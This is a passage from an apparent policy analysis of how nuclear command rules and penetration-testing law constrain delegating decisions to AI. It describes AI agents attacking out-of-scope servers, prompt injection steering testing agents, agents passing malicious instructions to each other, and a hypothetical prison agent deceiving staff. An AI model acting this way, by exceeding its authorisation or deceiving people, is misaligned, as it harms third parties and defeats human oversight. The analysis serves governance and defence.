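- a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident, or from one that a crew has jettisoned
- deliberate arming, launch or release without proper orders
- inadvertent arming, launch or release
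- unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or launch of a weapon.

The department added the digital wording in the December 2024 reissue, which it described in *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* as a way to integrate cybersecurity into surety. But under the instruction, a changed standard takes effect only after the department and the armed services revise their own rules to match. The Air Force's software manual, last amended in 2022, still lists the older fourth standard, which calls for adequate security and does not mention digital access.

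The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), approved in August, sets numerical safety limits for warheads. The chance that a new or refurbished weapon detonates before it receives its enabling signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. Work on a nuclear explosive needs two independent safeguards against each credible route to an unintended detonation. The department prefers to remove a hazard, then to engineer a barrier against it, and relies on procedures only when it can do neither. No comparable figure is public for the chance that a president receives a false warning, and the barriers against that are mostly procedures.

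### How certification treats software

The military must certify software before using it in a nuclear weapon system. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) covers any program that handles data to target, arm, launch, authorise or monitor a nuclear weapon. It defines "human intent" as an authorised person's action to begin a function that readies the weapon for use, and requires every signal that helps to ready a weapon to originate in such an action. The software may send the irreversible signal for launch or release only after two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident. It may send that signal automatically if people gave both affirmations earlier in the sequence. Cancelling must take only one human action.

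The manual also tells designers to avoid a system that automatically prearms a weapon unless an operator flips a switch to stop it. This is the "acts unless stopped" arrangement from the delegation table in the first section. The rule applies to all software, not only AI.

Software that learns fits these rules badly. Engineers write a conventional program line by line, and reviewers can read it. The behaviour of a neural network depends on a very large number of values, called weights, that training has set, and the code that runs the network reveals little about what it will do. The certification rules described here do not mention such systems, so the result depends on the design:

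- A model that goes on learning in service would almost certainly fail. The software may not modify its own instructions, and the Air Force may field only the configuration that it has certified. The manual counts parameters and data files as part of the software, so new weights would mean a new configuration.
- A language model that picks its words partly at random conflicts with the guidance that software should run reproducibly. For software that cancels a launch signal or makes a weapon safe, the manual prohibits random execution outright.
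- A model with fixed weights that always gives the same output for the same input could satisfy both of those rules. It would still have to get through verification.

Verifying the fixed model would be the hard part. In the most demanding form of verification, a team with management, funding and technical tools independent of the developers' examines the source code for sabotage as well as mistakes, and traces each test back to a safety requirement. The team can confirm that the weights have not changed since the last inspection, but it can't learn from the source code how the model will classify a radar track unlike any in its training data. If the model misclassifies that track, it can repeat the same error every time.

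The manual thus keeps most AI out of the arming and launch path, though it wasn't written to do so. It restricts planning much less. Aircraft mission-planning software needs no nuclear safety certification, because the operator establishes human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. If an AI tool proposed a target and an officer typed it in, that would count as human intent, even if the officer never rejected a proposal.

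A programme office that cannot meet a requirement may apply for a deviation, and the requirements themselves can also change. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists met in 2025 to rewrite the manual, partly to give weapons programmes more flexibility. The Air Force expected to publish the new version that year, but its website still had the 2022 text in July 2026.

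### Perimeter and other countries

Every nuclear state has to decide what happens if an attack kills the people who would order a launch. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort", which tell the captains of missile submarines what to do if they lose all communication. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives the best-known account. The leadership had to activate the system in a crisis. Perimeter then monitored sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether its links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, the power to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets,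 which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in operation.

A government that operated Perimeter could truthfully promise that a person would always make the final decision to launch. But a machine determined when that decision passed from the national leadership to a few junior officers, who would have known little beyond what the machine had detected. Perimeter used 1980s electronics, so a rule about automatic transfers of launch authority would have covered it even if a rule limited to AI did not.

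India and Pakistan depend less on one person's judgement because each places its nuclear weapons under a collective authority led by the prime minister. Saltini and colleagues point out that both countries also concentrate their command centres near the seat of government, which raises the worry that a single strike or failure could disable the whole system. A control that works in the United States may therefore have no counterpart in other countries.

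### Could an AI system launch a weapon?

An AI system almost certainly could not launch a nuclear weapon through the American chain of command. No AI system has the legal authority to order a launch. To get around the law, it would need the president's codes and a message that matched the authenticators the crews already hold. Two people at the launch controls would then have to act on that message, and most weapons would also need an unlocking code. Breaking into the communications network would overcome only one of these obstacles. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, gave the official position at the same event as Neuman, saying that a human would always make the decision, "and that human will be the president".

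The best argument that nuclear command needs no AI-specific rule is that law, procedure and hardware already prevent what a statute against AI launch authority would prohibit. Supporters can add that the existing controls are stricter than anything a legislature would likely write, since no AI bill sets a limit of one in a billion.

For the weapon and the order, the argument mostly passes the four tests. The controls cover every person and program in the path. They are excellent at prevention because the locks work before any harm occurs. Enforcement is internal but serious. Inspectors check the units that handle weapons, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency oversees those inspections.

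The durability of these controls is more mixed. A permissive action link stays in the weapon until someone rebuilds it, but most of the other controls are orders and instructions that the executive branch issued and can revise. The Department of Energy replaced both of its surety orders in August 2026 without a vote in Congress. Still, no government has much reason to weaken its control over its own warheads, and that interest probably protects the controls better than their legal form does.

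### The information that reaches the president

The controls are much weaker at the start of the chain. Some warning systems have been rigorously certified, including SBIRS, the main infrared satellite network. But Hays explains that the Pentagon is now adding many cheaper satellites, some of them commercial, and that systems without nuclear certification may contribute to the warning data. An alert from SBIRS alone might be enough to wake the president. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to poorer data from uncertified sensors, and how anyone can ensure surety when AI helps combine the data. Neither question has a public answer. Unlike the Air Force's software manual, the directives on certifying NC3 systems are classified, so they may be stricter than outsiders can tell.

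Many of the relevant systems also lie outside NC3. Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and that a "staggering" number of other networks and sensors feed into them or could. It would be impractical to certify all of those networks and sensors to nuclear standards. AI tools adopted for conventional work can therefore inform a nuclear decision even if no nuclear safety engineer has looked at them.

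Dual phenomenology offers some protection against AI errors as well as older ones, but it depends on people or systems comparing two kinds of evidence that have been kept separate. If one model merges satellite and radar data into a single picture before an officer sees either, a fault in that model can corrupt both, even though the sensors remain independent. A military could avoid this by also displaying an unmerged feed from each sensor, a technology-neutral fix of the kind that supporters of existing controls favour. Certification cannot settle whether officers with only minutes to decide would look at those feeds, because that depends on human behaviour.

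On 27 February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, brought together 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. The FAS report that followed in June, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (NC3), concluded that there was "no existing government guidance to manage or constrain" future AI integration in NC3. Participants knew of no agreed metrics for judging a proposed use of AI, or for comparing it with a non-AI change, such as a new doctrine that gave leaders more time.

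That finding is best read as a description of the public rules for warning and decision support in early 2025, where it matches the gaps in the published controls. The workshop was unclassified, so its participants could not report on secret guidance. Congress had also adopted a general policy statement on AI and nuclear safeguards two months earlier, and the Air Force's software manual constrains AI near the weapon.

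The same workshop identified old hardware as an unplanned barrier. Much of the American NC3 system was too old to run modern AI, although participants said that simpler, rule-based AI already helped to combine early-warning data. Obsolete hardware does quite well on the prevention test but fails the durability test, because the Pentagon is already paying to replace it.

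## How penetration testing is already controlled

Penetration testers are restrained mostly by a contract, the criminal law behind it, and professional habit. Penetration testing has no equivalent of the permissive action link, so a tester with a network connection and a working attack can aim it at the wrong machine about as easily as at the right one.

### One test from contract to report

The retailer from the first section wants someone to attack its online shop, and two public documents show how a careful tester would do it. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* comes from NIST, the American standards agency. The *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) contains the rules that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets for companies testing government systems. A private retailer does not have to follow either, but commercial contracts deal with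 the same risks.

A penetration test begins with a scoping meeting. The NCSC wants it to include the people who own the risks, technical staff who know where the organisation's systems end, and a qualified team leader. They agree on the system to test, the threats to imitate and the types of test. The testers describe their tools to show the customer that they are safe and come from a trusted source. The customer says what is too fragile to test. If a retailer excludes its stock database, the testers have to assess it another way, for example by comparing its version number with lists of known flaws.

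The retailer then signs a written authorisation for the systems it owns. Clients can be wrong about what they own, so NIST tells testers to use registration records to verify that every public address on the list belongs to the client. The firm that runs the payment server must also consent, or its server goes on the list of exclusions. If the shop runs on rented cloud machines, the cloud provider's terms apply as well. Amazon and Microsoft publish standing rules that let customers test their own rented systems but forbid some methods, such as flooding a server with traffic.

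Next, the rules of engagement give the test team authority to carry out defined activities without further permission, according to NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*. The client thus decides in advance which choices the tester may make alone. The rules also contain stop conditions. NIST suggests designing a test to stop when one more action would cause damage. If the tester finds a flaw in the shop's login page that exposes customer records, opening one dummy record is enough to prove the flaw exists, and copying the whole table would add risk but little further proof. Many contracts also require the tester to stop and call the client if there are signs of a real intruder.

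The NCSC requires the testers and the customer to stay in contact during the test so that the customer knows which attacks are under way. The testers must discuss any new tool before using it. They may not deliberately damage the system and must make reasonable efforts to avoid damaging it by accident. Sensitive data stays on the customer's network unless it is needed for the report. NIST suggests running the riskier attacks on a copy of the system containing fake personal data, but warns that copies usually differ from the original, so a test on one can miss real weaknesses.

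After the test, the testers remove whatever they left behind, as far as they can, and the customer checks the cleanup. The report lists the addresses that were in and out of scope and explains any change to the scope during the test. Once the customer confirms receiving the report, the testers erase the test data or move it to a secure archive.

Written permission can still fail to protect testers if people disagree about who had the authority to give it. In September 2019 a sheriff in Iowa jailed two testers who had entered the Dallas County courthouse at night under a contract with the state's judicial branch. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), deputies had already checked their authorisation and told them they could go. The two then faced felony charges carrying up to seven years in prison. The sheriff maintained that the state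 could not authorise anyone to break into the courthouse because it belonged to the county. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and SC Media reported that the county and its former sheriff settled for $600,000. The statement gives only the testers' side. The charges concerned a building, but the same dispute could arise over a computer if a parent company authorised an attack on a subsidiary's server.

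### What becomes unlawful outside the scope

A tester who knowingly breaks into the payment server without its owner's consent commits the same offence as any other intruder, regardless of what the retailer signed. The American offences are in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, and the British ones are in the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. For each offence, a prosecutor must prove a particular state of mind, called the mental element.

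| Offence | Conduct | Mental element | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2)(C) | Obtaining information through access without authorisation, or beyond it | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program or command that causes damage | Knowing transmission and intent to cause unauthorised damage | 10 years if the harm is on a statutory list, otherwise 1 |
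| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Causing damage through access without authorisation | Intentional access and recklessness about the damage | 5 years if the harm is on the list, otherwise 1 |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C) | Causing damage and loss through access without authorisation | Intentional access only | 1 year |
| UK section 1 | Making a computer do something in order to gain unauthorised access | Intent to gain access and knowledge that it is unauthorised | 2 years |
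| UK section 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that it is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about impairing a system or data | 10 years |
| UK section 3ZA | An unauthorised act that causes or risks serious damage, for example to human welfare or national security | Knowledge that it is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about the damage | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |

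The CFAA offences in the table concern a "protected computer", which includes any machine used in interstate or foreign commerce and so nearly everything on the internet. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. The statutory list of harms includes $5,000 of losses within a year and damage to ten or more protected computers. A tester who crashes a stranger's server could quickly cause $5,000 of loss, because the CFAA counts the cost of investigating and restoring the system.

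An honest mistake is usually not a crime in either country. A tester who mistypes an address and reaches a stranger's machine didn't intend to enter it, and section 1 of the British Act requires the person to know at the time that the access is unauthorised. The stranger may get little help from the CFAA's civil action, because a claimant must show a violation of the statute, including its mental element. That leaves a negligence claim, or any insurance and indemnities in the testing contract.

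### Straying inside the client's own network

The law is less clear about a tester who attacks a machine that the client owns but left out of the scope. In the United States, the starting point is *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that department rules allowed him to use only for work. On 3 June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three. SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States* summarises the holding as being that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas of a computer, such as files or databases, that are off limits to them. Van Buren was entitled to open the database, so his improper motive did not make the access criminal.

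Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, reads the ruling as turning the CFAA into a law of trespass, which asks whether a gate was open or closed to that user. The court did not settle what counts as a gate. One footnote points towards authentication, such as a password check, while another leaves open whether a limit in a contract or policy can count. This uncertainty is a problem for penetration testers because the scope of a test is usually set by contract. If only technical barriers count, a client who gives a tester an administrator's password and a list of forbidden folders may have left those folders open to the tester under the CFAA.

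The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a section of its manual for federal prosecutors, narrows the uncertainty in practice. Under the policy, last updated in May 2022, prosecutors will not charge someone with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking a condition in a contract. They may still bring that charge if the contract puts a particular file, folder or database off limits in all circumstances. So a tester who examines an agreed database outside the agreed hours has probably only breached the contract, but one who opens a database the client excluded altogether could face a charge. Prosecutors must also show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

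Limits on methods matter more for the damage offence in (a)(5)(A), which does not require unauthorised access. A tester who is authorised to use the shop's server can still commit this offence by crashing it on purpose after the client has banned such attacks.

British law tests for consent instead. Under section 17(5) of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and lacks consent to that kind of access from someone who is. In 1999 the House of Lords applied this test to an American Express employee who was allowed to open some customer accounts and had used that access to look at others. The judges held that permission to see some data did not extend to similar data. So a written exclusion is likely to carry more weight in Britain than *Van Buren* guarantees it in the United States. The consent must also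 cover access "by him", so a testing firm has good reason to name any subcontractor in the authorisation.

### Research without permission

Many people look for flaws in systems whose owners never hired them. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing and intended to do good-faith security research. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or fix a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security. Someone who looks for a flaw to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

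The policy might help a penetration tester who oversteps in good faith, but the protection is weak. By its own terms, nobody can enforce it against the government. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it does not affect civil claims. It also does not bind state or county officials, so it would not have helped the two men in Iowa. Britain has no statutory defence of this kind, although its government promised one in December 2025.

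### Certification and bank testing

In Britain, as in most countries, anyone may sell penetration tests without a licence. Singapore, which has required providers to hold a licence since 2022, is an exception. Elsewhere, the strictest standards apply when a government or regulator is the customer or has power over the customer.

CHECK is the NCSC's scheme for approving companies that test public bodies and critical infrastructure. *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025) describes it as mandatory for government and public-sector systems that hold classified data and optional for everyone else. The test team may include only people registered with the NCSC, who need security clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council. One named leader is responsible for the team's "behaviours, actions and advice" and must remain reachable throughout. The company's contract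 with its customer must let the NCSC see the report.

These rules were plainly written for human teams. An AI agent cannot hold a security clearance or a professional title, so a CHECK company would presumably have to treat it as a tool. Under the tool rules, the company would have to explain the agent to the customer, and the leader would remain accountable for the test. The rules fit reasonably well, but an agent that plans its own attacks is much harder to explain as safe than a port scanner.

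CREST, a non-profit body that began in Britain, accredits testing companies and examines individual testers in many countries. Its members accept a code of conduct, and customers can complain to CREST. A firm that loses its accreditation may lose clients who require it, but it can still sell tests to others.

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by regulators to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The testers attack live systems that support the firm's critical functions, imitating the methods of groups that threaten the firm. They must have professional indemnity insurance and either be certified or follow a formal code of conduct. The largest banks must hire outside testers. If an outside technology supplier's systems are in scope, the firm must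 secure the supplier's participation. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and can suspend it.

DORA does more to prevent harm than a typical commercial contract because it requires people with the power to stop the test to be in place before the test begins. It also makes testing compulsory, even for a bank that would rather not risk an attack on its live payment system.

### Controls on tools

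Some rules apply to hacking tools before anyone has used them. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program intending that someone use it for a computer crime, or believing that this is likely. Most hacking tools have legitimate uses, so whether supplying one is an offence usually depends on what the supplier intended or believed.

In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added export controls on systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, but not on the software itself. Intrusion software is designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections in order to take data or run outside instructions. Security researchers protested that the first version of the controls would stop them sharing information about flaws across borders, and in 2017 the members exempted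 vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The American rules, in force since 2022, let companies export many of these items without a licence unless they have reason to know that the buyer will use them on systems without the owner's authorisation.

These controls are suited to regulating companies that sell finished spyware to foreign governments. They have little effect on tools that anyone can download, because the American rules generally exempt published software. A general-purpose AI model would probably fall outside them too, even if it were very good at hacking, because nobody designed it specifically for intrusion.

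### The case that these controls are enough

The strongest argument for relying on this body of law is that an attack through an AI tool is still an attack by whoever ran it. In its advisory *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird expects courts to treat an agent as an instrument if its user told it to break in. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang take a similar view from the defender's side in *Cyber Offense* (2026). They argue that legal risk depends mainly on whether an action stays inside the organisation's own network, and that using AI does not change this or protect the organisation from liability.

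A 1991 appeals court decision supports holding people responsible for programs that run without them. In 1988 Robert Morris released a worm that copied itself across the early internet. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites the decision, which upheld his conviction under the CFAA although the worm had spread and caused damage without further direction from him. The court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage. The precedent therefore helps when someone sets out to break in. It is less useful when a tester gives an agent a lawful task and the agent goes out of scope. No criminal court had decided such a case when Alston & Bird wrote in July 2026.

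Writing in 2026 for BCS, the British professional body for computing, Richard Hanstock, a barrister who advises cybersecurity and AI companies, says that contracts have for three decades handled most of the risks that an AI-run test poses. The parties have to carry out each safeguard differently when an agent runs the test. A human tester slows down by instinct when a server struggles, and knows to stop once a flaw is proven. An agent needs a rate limit and an automatic stop to protect the server, and a coded rule telling it to cease once it has proven the flaw. Human testers can also say afterwards what they created on the client's system, but if an agent did the work, someone has to reconstruct this from the agent's own logs.

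This is good evidence that AI penetration testing can mostly be controlled without a new statute. But a clause that sets an automatic stop because the tester is an AI agent is an AI-specific rule, even if two companies wrote it rather than a legislature. Hanstock also lists problems that have no precedent in testing, including whether a client's authorisation covers actions the agent chose itself. Overall, the article fits the middle position better than the claim that nothing needs to change.

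The American government has adopted the argument as enforcement policy. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under Section 4, the attorney general must prioritise enforcing the CFAA and other existing criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to illegally break into or damage a computer. This expressly includes people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The order creates no new offence and does not change the mental elements of existing ones.

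Section 3 of the same order, which covers AI models themselves, sets up a classified process for deciding which models have advanced hacking abilities. It also creates a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. The administration relies on existing law to punish intrusions, but it evidently thinks prosecution needs to be supplemented by AI-specific measures before intrusions happen, as long as developers' participation is voluntary.

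### Coverage, prevention, enforcement and durability

The regime does best on coverage. The two hacking statutes apply to amateurs and professionals alike, whatever software they use, and the CFAA's definition of a person includes companies. Professional controls cover much less. A small unaccredited firm can sell an AI-run test to a private shop, and unless the client asks for more, only the general law and the contract govern it.

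Prevention is weaker. Scoping meetings, address checks and stop conditions prevent accidents only if the tester follows them. Neither hacking statute requires a tester to use a network filter that blocks traffic to addresses outside the scope, or to try a risky attack on a copy of the system first. Prosecution and damages come after an intrusion, which is tolerable for most commercial tests because the client has agreed to bear some risk, but the owner of the payment server had not agreed to bear any.

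Enforcement depends on someone noticing a violation. A CHECK customer can hold a named leader responsible, and a government agency can read the report. An ordinary client may have little besides the tester's own logs, and a third party may not know that a test took place. Cohen and colleagues report that when Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during evaluations, two of them had not detected it before Anthropic told them. Even after a victim finds an intrusion, a prosecutor has to prove what the person behind it knew or intended.

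Only Congress or Parliament can repeal the statutes, but the policies that make the American statute workable for honest testers are easier to undo. The Justice Department can rewrite its charging policy without a vote, and a president can revoke an executive order in a day. Political reaction can also make the law harsher on testers. De Mercurio and Wynn say that Iowa responded to their arrest with restrictions that sharply limit this kind of security testing, which would give the state fewer chances to find unlocked doors like those they reported.

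## The case that delegating decisions to AI changes the risk

The case for new rules starts from the fact that many controls in nuclear command and penetration testing depend on a person who can notice a problem, doubt what a screen shows or refuse to go on. For example, a list of excluded addresses keeps a tester away from the payment server only if someone recognises the server and stops. Delegating the decision to AI removes that person or leaves them with less to do. The written rule then prevents less harm than before, even though its wording is unchanged and has no legal gap.

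Lessig made the same kind of argument about the shopkeeper who could see that a customer was a child. The argument does not apply equally to every control. A permissive action link stays locked without the right code, so delegating decisions elsewhere in the system doesn't weaken it. Delegation could far more easily remove a warning officer's scepticism. Anyone who makes the argument has to show which person made a given control work and what is lost when AI takes over that person's decisions.

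### The person who might refuse

An official who receives an unlawful order has a personal reason to refuse it, because obeying could lead to prison or a lawsuit. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, point out that an AI agent faces neither. If its developers have trained it only to serve its user, it has no reason to follow the law except to keep the user out of trouble. They call such systems "AI henchmen" and worry most about governments using them, because they could replace the soldiers, police and civil servants who might refuse to help an aspiring dictator.

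Their clearest example is a prison. A warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner permanently loses some eyesight. Under current American law, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue the agent, because the statute applies only to a "person". The medical staff would not be liable, because the agent had deceived them, and in a state with strong legal immunity the prisoner could not sue the government either. The prisoner would then have no remedy, even though the rule against withholding treatment had not changed.

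In nuclear command, doubt matters most at the start of the chain, where crews judge whether a warning is real. A Soviet officer made that judgment in 1983, when satellites falsely detected American missiles. An officer can distrust a warning for reasons that aren't in the procedure. Software can also reject a false alarm, but only if its designers prepared it for something similar.

In penetration testing, a client who wants to spy on a rival could list the rival's server as a target and call the job a test. A human tester who looks up the server's owner can refuse the job, and would risk their career by continuing. An AI agent could also look up the owner if someone has built in that step.

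Using AI need not eliminate refusals, since AI companies train their models to turn down many hacking requests. A dishonest client may find it easier to hire an unscrupulous tester than to get around that training. But with AI, the developer decides months in advance which requests to refuse, without knowing the particular case.

### Speed

Digital Today reported in spring 2026 on a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. One task was to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. AISI thought a human expert could need about 12 hours for it, and the model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds.

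An AI agent's speed can weaken any control that relies on someone interrupting the work. The EU's rules for bank testing require a control team that can suspend a test. If a human tester spends a day preparing an attack on a live payment system, the team has a day to object, but if an agent needs only ten minutes, the team may learn about the attack from its effects. A pause before each risky step would restore that time but lose much of the speed the bank was paying for.

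A missile's flight time limits how long a president has to respond to an attack, so AI could help by finishing the analysis sooner. If it saved four minutes, the president could use them to consult advisers, or the military could come to expect its orders four minutes earlier. Doctrine and habit would determine which happens, whatever the rules about who holds launch authority. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, said the most consequential risks may come from AI "accelerating decision cycles" and shaping what commanders believe, rather than from AI having direct authority over weapons.

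### Cost and scale

Hacking laws have always been easier to enforce because skilled hackers are scarce. Prosecutors can pursue only a limited number of cases, which is tolerable if few people can break into a well-defended network.

In December 2026, AISI published evidence that this shortage may be ending. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which the two OpenAI models had to take control of the research systems on a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra,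 against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. In April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to fully complete a test on an easier, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
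- The network had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- One standard set of Windows protections was off, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.
- A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

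A company with an alert security team might well have stopped them. The price is still the most important result for the argument about scale, because an attacker who fails at one company can try the next. A thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to $168,000. Criminals cannot simply buy this service because the public versions have safeguards, but those safeguards don't cover models that anyone can download. In 2025 AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at hacking. It later measured a smaller gap, but that was before the large advances of spring 2026.

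Defenders also benefit from the falling price of finding vulnerabilities. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports on AI that uncovered flaws in internet-connected devices, including equipment in critical infrastructure. Owners still have to repair these flaws, which can take much longer than finding them.

Scale can also make tolerable conduct harmful. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate for acts that are harmless when a person does them but damaging at superhuman speed or volume. For example, ten thousand agents that scan a stranger's server by mistake could overload it, whereas one tester making the same mistake would only be a nuisance. In nuclear warning, crews will receive more tracks than they can examine as the Pentagon adds satellites. Somebody or something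 will have to choose which tracks they see, and the Pentagon could end up delegating that choice to software just to keep up.

### Shared errors

Two checkers who rely on the same AI model can make the same mistake, just as two officers who read the same incorrect display can.

Suppose two officers each fail to recognise 1 false alarm in 100, and their mistakes are independent. Both will miss the same one in 1 case in 10,000. Now give them the same AI assessment, which is also wrong 1 time in 100. In half of cases both officers simply accept it, and in the other half they judge independently as before. The chance that both miss a false alarm becomes

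$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.0001 = 0.00505,$$

or about 1 in 200. This is roughly fifty times as high as before, although the AI is exactly as accurate as either officer. An inspector who tested the officers one at a time would notice nothing, because each of them still misses 1 in 100.

More generally, let $p$ be each officer's miss rate, $q$ the AI's error rate and $s$ the share of cases in which both officers accept its assessment. The joint miss rate is $sq + (1-s)p^2$. Deferring to the AI raises this rate unless $q$ is at most $p^2$, so here the AI would have to be wrong no more than 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times less often than either officer. If the AI errs as often as an officer and both accept its assessment in only 1 case in 100, the joint miss rate still nearly doubles.

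These numbers are illustrative. Officers who share training and displays are never fully independent, so the real starting risk is probably higher than 1 in 10,000 and the increase smaller. Experiments on automation bias can measure how often people accept a machine's answer.

Security teams already delegate this kind of checking to AI. Markovic (2026), in *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded once an AI agent checks*, describes an AI agent that reviewed 9,967 high-severity findings and re-graded 75% of them. For about half of its verdicts, the agent used evidence beyond the item that triggered the alert, so the new grades may well be better than the old ones. But if a tester, the client's security team and an outside auditor all start from the revised list, a dangerous flaw that the agent wrongly downgraded could look minor to all three.

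The remedy is the same in both domains and fairly cheap. Each checker records a judgement before seeing the AI's.

### Manipulated inputs

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it does not reliably distinguish between them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, document or other content the model will read, and the model follows them. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, September 2026) reported that attackers were exploiting AI agents and prompt injection in companies.

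Penetration-testing agents are badly exposed to malicious text because they have to read content from the system under test. Hanstock observes that a human tester "cannot be reprogrammed by reading a webpage", but an agent can. Text planted on the retailer's site might lead the agent to attack the payment server, even though the rules of engagement exclude that server. The parties can agree in advance on who pays for the damage, but their contract cannot make the agent reliable and does not bind the payment server's owner.

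Agents can also mislead each other. Hanstock cites November 2025 research by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, on how attackers can exploit the trust between two legitimate agents to pass malicious instructions. The researchers found no flaw in the protocol connecting the agents, but the agents trusted each other by default. An outsider might also pose as the client's authorised testing agent. People tend to catch a human impostor through a phone call or an invoice that looks wrong, but a client who deals with an agent through a dashboard has fewer such clues.

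An enemy could try to spoof a nuclear warning filter by feeding false signals to its sensor. Spoofing can fool people too, and a second kind of sensor helps against it whether a person or a program compares the readings. AI adds a new difficulty because an enemy who obtained a copy of the model could search in private for signals that it misclassifies, which nobody can do with a particular duty officer. A filter that reads only radar measurements is not open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text, but decision-support systems that also take in intelligence reports would be open to both attacks.

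### Missing intent and the responsibility gap

When an agent picks its own target, nobody may have had the mental element that a hacking offence requires. The testing firm may have wanted the agent to stay inside the scope, and courts do not treat the agent as having a mind. Hanstock adds that Parliament wrote the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 with human decision-makers in mind, and no reported British case settles whether a client's permission to a firm covers the choices of the firm's agent. Some contracts now say it does, but no court has ruled on the wording.

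Nuclear safety rules have a similar weakness, because an officer who types in a target proposed by an AI without thinking about it still satisfies the Air Force's test of human intent.

Philosophers noticed the problem long before AI agents were in use. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, but that blaming them for what a learning machine does would be unfair because neither can predict its behavior. He concluded that society would have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a gap in responsibility.

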